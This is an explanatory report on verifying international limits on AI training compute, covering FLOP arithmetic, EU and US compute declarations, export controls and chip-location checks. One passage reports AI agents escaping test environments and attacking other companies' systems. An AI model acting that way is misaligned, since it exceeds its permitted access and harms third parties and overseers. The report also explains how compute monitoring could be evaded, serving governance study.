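# Auditing AI chips and clusters: what a compute agreement would have to verify, and who could verify it

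## What an audit of AI compute has to establish

An audit of AI compute, the calculating work that AI chips do, checks the owner's claims about how many chips there are, where they are and what they have calculated. Several draft international agreements that would limit or supervise the largest AI projects have prompted interest in such audits. A state that accepted a limit would want evidence that its rivals had kept to it, and would have to offer evidence in return. It might, for example, have to convince them that no cluster on its territory has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. European and American laws already impose duties at thresholds of about this size.

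Research on how to test such a claim is new. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found only a handful of papers on the subject from 2023 to 2025. Their RAND working paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews and breaks the problem into parts that later technical papers have adopted.

### The terms of the claim

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for AI work. Analysts usually use Nvidia's H100 as the reference and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds. A cluster is many AI chips joined by fast links so that they can work on one task. Training sets a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. The same chips can do both, so an inspector who counts the chips in a hall learns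 their capacity but very little about how they were used.

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for numbers with decimals. A FLOP total measures work, and FLOP per second measures speed. According to the practical guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), the H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, or about 10^15, in a number format common in training. At that speed, one chip would need more than three thousand years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

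The claim itself has gaps. A developer could split one training run across five clusters and keep each below the limit. Baker and colleagues close that gap by treating all the chips under one owner's control as a single cluster, even when they are in different places. The words "on our territory" leave out chips that a company rents abroad. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, also mentions this workaround.

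"Trained a model" is also vague, because it may or may not include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI models and hardware, puts fine-tuning in a separate column from the main total. By that convention, a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP of original training and 5 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning stays under the limit, even though the sum exceeds it. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this by setting a separate threshold for later training.

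### Why large AI work leaves physical traces

Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and chips. Baker and colleagues argue that chips are the easiest of these to account for without inspecting everything else. Data and algorithms fit on a few disks. Heavy electricity use is hard to hide, but factories and hospitals use electricity too. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised, and they are bulky in the quantities that matter.

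*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain for AI chips that depends on a few firms. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier with access to these companies could count new chips at the source, but counting existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and 20,000 chips, about one in a thousand, could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months.

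Running chips also draw power and give off heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.08 (the 2025 value) for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives nearly 1.4 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, 20,000 H100s need about 28 megawatts (MW) and 100,000 need about 138 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure, 10 MW for 10,000 chips. As of November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was an Amazon site that serves the AI developer Anthropic. It had about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment, more than the city of San Diego draws on average.

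All of these traces are stronger evidence of capacity than of use. Average power consumption at the sites that Epoch AI tracks is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, and many different patterns of use could produce a power bill in that range.

### The arithmetic

The simplest estimate of how much compute a run consumed starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak used × time

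Chips never sustain their peak speed, because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Large training runs typically use 30–50% of peak, according to Epoch AI. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% of it, 20,000 chips do 8 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 after 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With 100,000 chips, this takes about 29 days. The table below repeats the calculation for three shares of peak. Its last row uses the capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected for Colossus 2, xAI's largest site.

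| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Days to 10^26 FLOP at 30% use | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 193 | 145 | 116 |
| 100,000 | 39 | 29 | 23 |
| 1,400,000 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

An auditor has to know how many chips were used, of what type, for how long, and at what share of their peak performance. An error in any of these causes a proportional error in the total. Suppose the auditor knows that 20,000 H100s spent 145 days on one model. The run came to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips averaged 30% of peak, which is within the agreed limit, but 1.25 × 10^26 if they averaged 50%, which exceeds it. Satellite images and customs records can't show the share of peak used. It is also poorly documented, and Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models in a study of training trends.

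A site as large as the one in the bottom row of the table could in principle start and finish a forbidden run between two weekly visits. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so inspections that are frequent enough this year may not be next year.

The second way to estimate compute ignores the hardware and starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

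Tokens are the fragments of words or other data that the model reads, counted again each time it passes over the same data. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, on the forward pass through the model. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to adjust each parameter, requires about four more, which gives the factor of six. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

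The two estimates can differ for innocent reasons. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. If a tenth of the trillion parameters are active for any token, training on 17 trillion tokens takes 10^25 FLOP, and an auditor who multiplied by the full count would overestimate it tenfold. The hardware estimate also includes crashed runs and repeated calculations that don't show up in the finished model. The number format matters too, since chips work faster on less precise numbers. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical model whose total could shift by a factor of four because its developers did not report how the chip did its arithmetic. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, argues that as chip designs diverge, a FLOP on one chip is becoming less comparable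 to a FLOP on another.

Outsiders' estimates have wide margins of error for these reasons. Even the estimates Epoch AI rates "confident", its best category, can be off by a factor of three in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports and falls in a category that allows an error of a factor of about 31. Such estimates are good enough for charting trends, but they are too imprecise to show whether a training run used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

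An auditor can also look for a disagreement between the work the chips did and the work the declared models required. If the chips did much more, something else was running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure based on this principle, called compute accounting. The operator, which runs the chips, keeps a register of what they did. The verifier, which does not trust the operator, confirms the entries and then checks whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough for a violation.

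How well this works depends on the margin of error in measuring chip use. Suppose an operator runs a cluster of 100,000 chips for one year and declares 30% use while achieving 50%. A verifier who cannot tell the two apart could miss six training runs at the limit, because the undeclared fifth of peak capacity comes to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Four tasks, and why one perfect answer is not enough

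Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into four tasks, numbered 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B. As an example of how the tasks fit together, an operator with 100,000 chips might declare that it carried out one training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP over the past year.

Task 1A is to establish that the declared work happened as the operator claims, with the declared model, data and code. Even if the verifier does this perfectly, the run would account for only about 23 days of the cluster's year. In the other 342 days, the same chips could have done more than ten runs at the limit. Task 2A is to rule out that possibility by showing that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale.

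Even if the verifier succeeds there too, the operator may own a second, undeclared cluster in a building that nobody has inspected. Task 2B is to show that no such clusters exist, and perfect records from every known site contribute almost nothing to it.

Task 1B is to check whether the declared work met the rule. For a compute limit, the verifier only has to compare the declared compute with the limit. This check is still needed, because an operator could honestly declare a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that exceeded the limit, and the declaration would pass every check of accuracy. For other rules, this task is the hard part. If an agreement forbade training on certain biological data, or required that a model lack some dangerous ability, the verifier would need tests for those properties, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are still limited.

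An operator who wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks. If the verifier would catch a false declaration 99 times in 100 but a hidden cluster only one time in five, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about one in five. Baker and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb, with the exception that an operator might cheat a little in two places. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, an operator could use 0.6 × 10^26 in a known data centre and the same amount in a hidden one, which adds up to 1.2 × 10^26 but stays below the limit in each place. They suggest setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the agreement's limit.

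Proposals for particular devices tend to cover only some of the tasks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment to record the traffic in and out of a data centre, intended for tasks 1A and 2A. The paper does not address whether declared work is lawful, and it excludes hidden clusters from its scope.

Not every agreement needs all four. A cap on how many chips a state may own requires a declaration of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters, but no check of what the chips calculate. A promise to do something, such as running a safety test, is easier to check than a promise not to do something, because the operator can produce the evidence. The claim about 10^26 FLOP is a promise not to do something, so it needs all four.

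Which task is hardest depends on where the limit is set. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would forbid training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. By the arithmetic above, 200 chips drawing less than 0.3 MW could exceed the 10^24 limit in 145 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as limits fall, the search for hidden capacity becomes unworkable first, because a small site looks like any other commercial building. Monitoring known chips remains workable at lower limits than the search does, though its cost rises with the number of sites. The draft treaty on superintelligence would cover any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers.

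### Evidence against secrecy

To check a declaration thoroughly, a verifier would like to see the model's parameters, training data and code. These are the assets AI companies guard most closely, and a rival state would gain a great deal by copying them. The operator therefore has good reason to withhold them even when its declaration is accurate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief calls this the transparency-security tradeoff.

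The tension is sharper for some disclosures than for others. A list of data centres with their chip counts reveals much less than a description of what ran in them. The list could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite the same risk. The two methods of estimating compute also differ in how much they reveal. The hardware formula uses facts about buildings and machines, while the model formula uses the parameter count and the amount of training data, which describe the product itself. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it can, because it then doesn't have to guess what share of the chips' peak performance was used. A suspicious verifier has a reason to prefer the hardware formula, since a count from the model is only as accurate as the operator's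 description of the model.

Most technical proposals try to let the verifier test secret material without reading it. One tool for this is the hash, a short string of digits that a standard procedure calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the contents from the hash, and changing one character of the file changes the hash. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier receives only hashes of the data centre's traffic while the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later challenges a record, the operator has to produce data that match the hash, so it cannot substitute another version.

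A hash commits the operator to showing particular material, but a machine still has to examine that material. Several papers propose doing this in a mutually verified data centre, a facility that both sides have checked and that takes in the secret evidence but releases only a verdict. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the computers, so that it can trust the result, and that the operator control everything that leaves the building.

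Even then, the two demands conflict over the tests. An operator that sees the tests in advance can prepare a model to pass them, but one that does not see them cannot rule out that a "test" is really a program for copying the model. Baker and colleagues answer that a simple pass or fail result can carry very little stolen information, and that the facility's software could block tests from reading individual parameters. They concede that someone might still smuggle data out, for instance through bribery, but note that operators already run this risk in their own data centres. That comparison slightly understates the risk, because an operator chooses its own staff but not a rival's inspectors.

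### Six layers of verification

The same paper groups the available methods into six layers. Each is a family of methods that, in a full version, would address all four tasks:

1. Security features inside the AI chips would make the chips keep signed records of their own work.
2. Network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data on a cable, would let a verifier compare the traffic between chips with the declared work.
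3. Off-chip sensors would measure physical signals such as power draw, while trusted computers repeated samples of the declared work and checked that it accounted for the total.
4. Whistleblower programmes would give employees a protected way to report a violation.
5. Interviews would put questions to the operator's staff and look for inconsistencies in the answers.
6. National intelligence agencies would collect evidence with their own sources, with or without the other side's consent.

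Baker and colleagues call these layers "largely independent" and believe that each could eventually verify compliance alone. They think the technical layers could probably be circumvented until much more research is done. The three layers that depend on people could be used soon, but they are uncertain how reliable those would be. A cheating state could share the secret with only a few loyal employees.

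The case that the layers are independent is least convincing for hidden clusters. Chips that block forbidden work would help only after someone had traced the factories that make chips and the older clusters that lack the feature. According to the paper, that tracing would probably rely mostly on people and satellite images, so the on-chip method is only partly redundant with the other layers. A failure in tracing chips would weaken several layers at once.

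## Compute declarations in European and American law

Some developers already have to calculate how much compute went into a model and, above a threshold, tell an authority. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which cover general-purpose AI models, those that can perform many different tasks. Several American states also use compute thresholds, mainly to decide which companies must publish safety plans. Both the EU and the states rely on the developer's own compute figure.

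### The European threshold and what counts towards it

Under *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text of July 2026), the Commission presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the threshold. An internal note made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the July text still has the original number.

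*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, companies should estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins, because they reserve chips well in advance, and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes how it was estimated. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but has to supply the evidence.

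The guidelines accept estimates based on either the hardware or the model, provided they are accurate to within 30%. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format, which resolves one of the ambiguities in outside estimates.

As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning as well as the original training. They should also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training material produced by another model), even if they discarded some of that data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100.

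Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. They may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one.

These exclusions make sense for judging what a single model can do, but they make an audit harder. Suppose a developer's chips performed 2 × 10^25 operations in a year, and the developer declares that one model used 9 × 10^24. It could lawfully attribute the other 1.1 × 10^25 to experiments and tests. An auditor who knew only the cluster's total could not disprove this. The auditor would also need to know what each job was for.

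### A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer declares a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With 4,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed, the run would take about 65 days. If the developer actually used 25 trillion tokens over 109 days, the true total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the declaration would be false.

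The developer would not notify the Commission, because the declared figure is below the threshold. It would record the figure in the model's technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires this documentation to include the compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request the documentation. The developer would not have to draw up the documentation if it released the model under a qualifying open-source licence, because the open-source exemption covers models without systemic risk.

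A figure of 9 × 10^24 reported in good faith is also ambiguous, because with the permitted 30% error the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The total is sure to be below the 10^25 threshold only if the developer reports less than about 7.7 × 10^24.

Several records could reveal the false figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that the authority compare estimates from different methods. In this example, the declared tokens give 9 × 10^24 and the real chip time gives 1.5 × 10^25, a ratio of 1.7. The study treats a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, and notes that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. This lie is therefore too small for the comparison to expose. If the developer also falsified the number of days, there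 would be no gap.

Electricity records would be harder to falsify, because the supplier has its own meter readings. At nearly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 65 days of training would use about 8.6 gigawatt-hours, and 109 days would use about 14.3. The comparison only works if the auditor can separate this run's electricity use from that of everything else in the building.

If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company's bill would show about 10.4 million chip-hours where the declaration implies 6.2 million. The developer could explain the difference by saying that its chips averaged 24% of peak, not 40%. That is below the usual range for large runs, but crashes or slow networking might account for it. To rule this out, an auditor would need the performance data that cloud companies collect for their own purposes, or training logs showing how many tokens the model processed. The logs are the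 most direct evidence, but the developer holds them and could alter them.

Erben and colleagues consider using cloud records technically feasible but legally difficult. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A developer could also split a run across several cloud companies, or might belong to the same company as its supplier. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company for data to prove compliance, but a developer that wasn't complying would presumably not take part.

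The authority could also estimate from a model's test scores how much compute it probably needed. The study proposes this for spot checks on models that their developers say are clearly below the threshold. It is less likely to help here, since better data or a better algorithm could explain the same scores.

Employees are the remaining source of evidence. An engineer who knows that the run lasted 109 days can report this through the AI Office's secure whistleblower tool, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced along with the start of enforcement.

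Erben and colleagues conclude that comparing documents cannot reliably detect fraud. A direct check would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include supplying incorrect or misleading information, so the hypothetical developer would risk one if it repeated its false figure in reply to a request.

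If the documents are insufficient, *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what evaluators may access, which can include the model's weights (its parameters), source code, hosting infrastructure and anything else the developer's own employees can reach.

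The Commission chooses the experts from its scientific panel, through an open call or by public procurement. It considers whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and looks at their contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer doesn't hire the experts, but it can object to an appointment. The experts need no separate accreditation, but they must meet the selection criteria, declare their interests and protect any secrets they see.

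These powers go further than most proposals for international inspection, but their purpose is to evaluate models. An expert with the weights could count the parameters and confirm that there are 100 billion, but could not tell from the weights whether the developer trained the model on 15 or 25 trillion tokens. The regulation's list of possible forms of access does not mention the training cluster or its job logs, though the list is open-ended and the Commission could request the logs as documents. Normally, the Commission reads the developer's compute figure without measuring compute itself.

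### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

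Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions from the Commission. One dealt with security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By Mondaq's description, neither set tested the accuracy of compute figures.

In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that her staff lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves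 did not always know what their agents were doing. A false compute figure would be harder to notice than these attacks because it has no outside victim to report it.

It is also unclear whether the law applies before a model goes on sale. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules would not apply during testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market. Some lawyers doubt that the rules would apply even in that case. An international limit on training would have to cover models that nobody intends to sell.

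### American laws and the market for auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The hypothetical developer would be outside the law even if it reported its compute accurately, because its 1.5 × 10^25 operations are less than a sixth of the threshold.

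Whether SB 53 applies to a larger developer depends on a compute total that the developer calculates itself. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists the main duties: large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These duties do not include filing a compute total. SB 53 also does not require an independent audit, so a developer that wants outside testing chooses and pays the tester. The law protects employees who report violations, and an employee may be the most likely source of evidence that a model reported at 9 × 10^25 actually exceeded the compute threshold.

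New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, but it will still depend on their own statements.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. How useful these audits are for checking compute will depend on the records that developers keep. A large cluster can finish a training run in weeks, so an auditor who comes once a year will probably arrive too late to see it. An audit that only compares a company's safety plan with its procedures could miss a false compute total. To test the total, the auditor would need the job logs and cloud bills from the months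 between audits.

California's 2026 laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with who does the auditing. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers' safety practices. AB 1405, as introduced that year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Such rules can help exclude incompetent or compromised auditors, but they do not give a good auditor access to a cluster. Neither original bill set out a way to measure compute.

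In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the auditor could not compel a company to open its logs.

### What domestic audits could offer a treaty

An international regime would need people who can read a training log and judge whether the reported share of peak chip speed is plausible. Some could learn to do this through European evaluations and the Illinois audits. The regime would also need past records. Annex XI already requires many developers to document compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission's counting rules could give a treaty a starting point for its definitions. A government that signed a compute limit would also need legal power to inspect its own companies,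 and the European regulation shows how a legislature might write that power.

Some of its provisions would not transfer easily to an agreement between rival states. The Commission can order a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which keeps the tests secret from the developer. A state would be much less willing to grant that power to a rival's inspectors, because it would lose its record of what they had copied.

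Domestic audits also leave out some of the projects that a rival would worry about most. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even for commercial models, the European experts must keep what they see confidential, so a foreign government would learn at most their conclusion. If the US government told China that American auditors had found no violation at an American cluster, China would have to trust auditors who answer to American law, and a government that had broken the agreement would have good reason to give the same assurance.

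## American export controls and the location of chips

The United States already checks AI chips in other countries, and does so without a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, requires sellers to get a licence to export advanced chips to certain countries and companies, and tries to find out afterwards whether the chips stayed where the licence allowed.

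The strictest rules apply to Macau and to the 22 countries, including China, that are under an American arms embargo and that BIS lists as Country Group D:5. The rules depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going, so a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS confirmed the headquarters rule on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

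An auditor therefore has to check that the chip is in a permitted place and that the company using it has no restricted parent. Verifiers of a compute treaty would need both facts too, because they can't add up a developer's compute without knowing which chips the developer controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) calls the two checks end-location and end-user verification, and also covers end-use verification, which checks what the computing power is used for.

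### Locating a chip by signal delay

A verifier can limit where a chip might be by timing its reply to a message. A server that the verifier trusts, at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

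greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in one millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has gone out and back, so the chip is at most 150 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. A cautious verifier would use 150 km, because an operator could replace part of the fibre with radio links that run at nearly full light speed.

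Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in a data centre across the strait in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal would take at least 17 ms to travel there and back at the speed of light, or about 26 ms through fibre. If the chip replies within 10 ms, it is within 1,500 km of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen. This check doesn't need precise timing, but checking a site 30 km from a forbidden border is much harder. Even a server next to the site would need the reply within 0.2 ms to rule out a chip across the border, and the chip might take longer than that just to sign the message.

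The method gives only an upper bound on the chip's distance. Indirect cable routes, queues at routers and the time needed for signing all make the chip look farther away than it is. A reply after 30 ms could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected machine in the next room. An honest operator can show that its chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved it. Using more servers helps, because each reply places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

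The random number prevents the chip from preparing its answer early, and the key prevents another machine from answering in its place. Without a key, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer at the Malaysian site to reply while the real chip worked in China. The test locates the key, so it locates the chip only if nobody can copy the key out of the hardware. A smuggler who did could put the copy in the cheap computer and pass every test.

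A chip that is switched off sends no reply, so the verifier can't tell whether it is broken, in a warehouse or already in Shenzhen. Avellar notes that the method gives little visibility during shipping and storage, before the chips are installed. A smuggler who diverts a crate at that stage never has to fake a reply. An agency could require every chip to answer once a week and investigate those that don't, but chips that haven't been diverted go offline too. If 1% of 100,000 chips were out of service in a given week, the agency would have 1,000 to investigate. Avellar suggests using delay checks for first detection, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong.

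### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's chips are the main subject of these controls, and the company already sells them to data centres around the world. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for customers who wanted to manage large numbers of chips. The customer installs a small program on each server. According to TechSpot, the first version of this program sent its readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, where the customer could see the equipment's condition and physical location.

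The agent collects much more than location. NVIDIA lists the chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory and errors, along with the server's network and disk activity and its installed software. The agent also records utilisation, which could interest a treaty verifier, but the usual utilisation reading measures how much of the time a chip is doing anything at all. A chip can be busy all day at 30% of its peak speed, so the reading would not give a verifier the share of peak speed needed to calculate total FLOP.

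Nvidia's cryptographic check of a chip's identity and integrity, a form of attestation, works only on Blackwell and newer chips. According to Nvidia's installation notes, the tool runs without this check on older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. The evidence for those chips comes from software on a server that the customer controls, and a customer with full control of the machine could alter what the software reports.

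How the tool establishes location is also unclear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server readings and communication delays, but according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not specified how it will check location during audits. If the check relies on the server's internet address, a customer could disguise the location much more easily than with a signed and timed reply.

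On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is meant to let them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and that the company would continue to visit customers after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

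Those 100,000 chips are about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate exist worldwide. The new requirement will raise the number, but Nvidia gave no start date and disclosed no penalty for companies that refuse. Nvidia also announced it only for neoclouds, so a foreign manufacturer or research institute that buys chips for its own use may not have to install anything.

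### BIS as an auditor

BIS gets its powers over these chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can refuse a licence, attach conditions to one and restrict future sales to a company that breaks them. Its authority continues after the first sale, because the rules also cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. But BIS has no police force abroad, so an American official who wants to inspect a data centre in Malaysia needs the owner's cooperation. The owner usually has a commercial reason to cooperate, because it wants to buy more chips.

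An end-use visit is the most direct check available. An official goes to the site, compares the serial numbers on the machines with the export records, and looks at whether the business matches its description. At a site with 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, one person spending two minutes on each server would need more than 80 hours, so in practice an inspector would check a sample. If 10% of the servers are missing, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing server. If 1% are missing, which would still be 200 chips, the chance falls to about 26%.

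Even a perfect visit shows only that the chips were there that day. Avellar recommends reserving visits for high-risk exports because they are expensive. Video tours cost less but are easier to stage, and a dishonest operator could now generate the footage with AI.

Avellar describes the agency's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and judges that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall. The guide therefore favours methods that don't require many more government staff. Exporters could do some of the checking, as Nvidia does now, though they profit from the sales they are supposed to police. Independent auditors could also do it, but BIS has not yet set up a system to accredit them.

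### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia instead of smuggling one. The chip stays where the exporter sent it and passes any location test, while the customer sends its data over the internet and gets a trained model back. BIS previously advised that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity in this way, because the provider did not ship anything to the customer.

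The Bureau of Industry and Security changed course with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer later. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

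The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. At its 16-bit peak speed, an H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 reach the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP and about 13 months to perform 10^25. BIS is therefore watching for much smaller customers than a treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would require.

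The threshold also covers "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are sites networked to share resources and work as one. Including them partly closes a gap that a developer could exploit by splitting a training run across several clusters. The threshold may be hard to apply when the sites belong to different companies, because each company sees only its own share of the customer's work.

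Sellers do most of the checking. They must obtain records of how the data centre screens its customers, including whether restricted companies indirectly own or control those customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if a data centre does not supply enough information, this counts as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. The rule also covers intermediaries that train models on a restricted company's behalf. These checks concern corporate ownership, which investigators can often verify against public filings, but they are less useful against a front company whose paperwork is in order.

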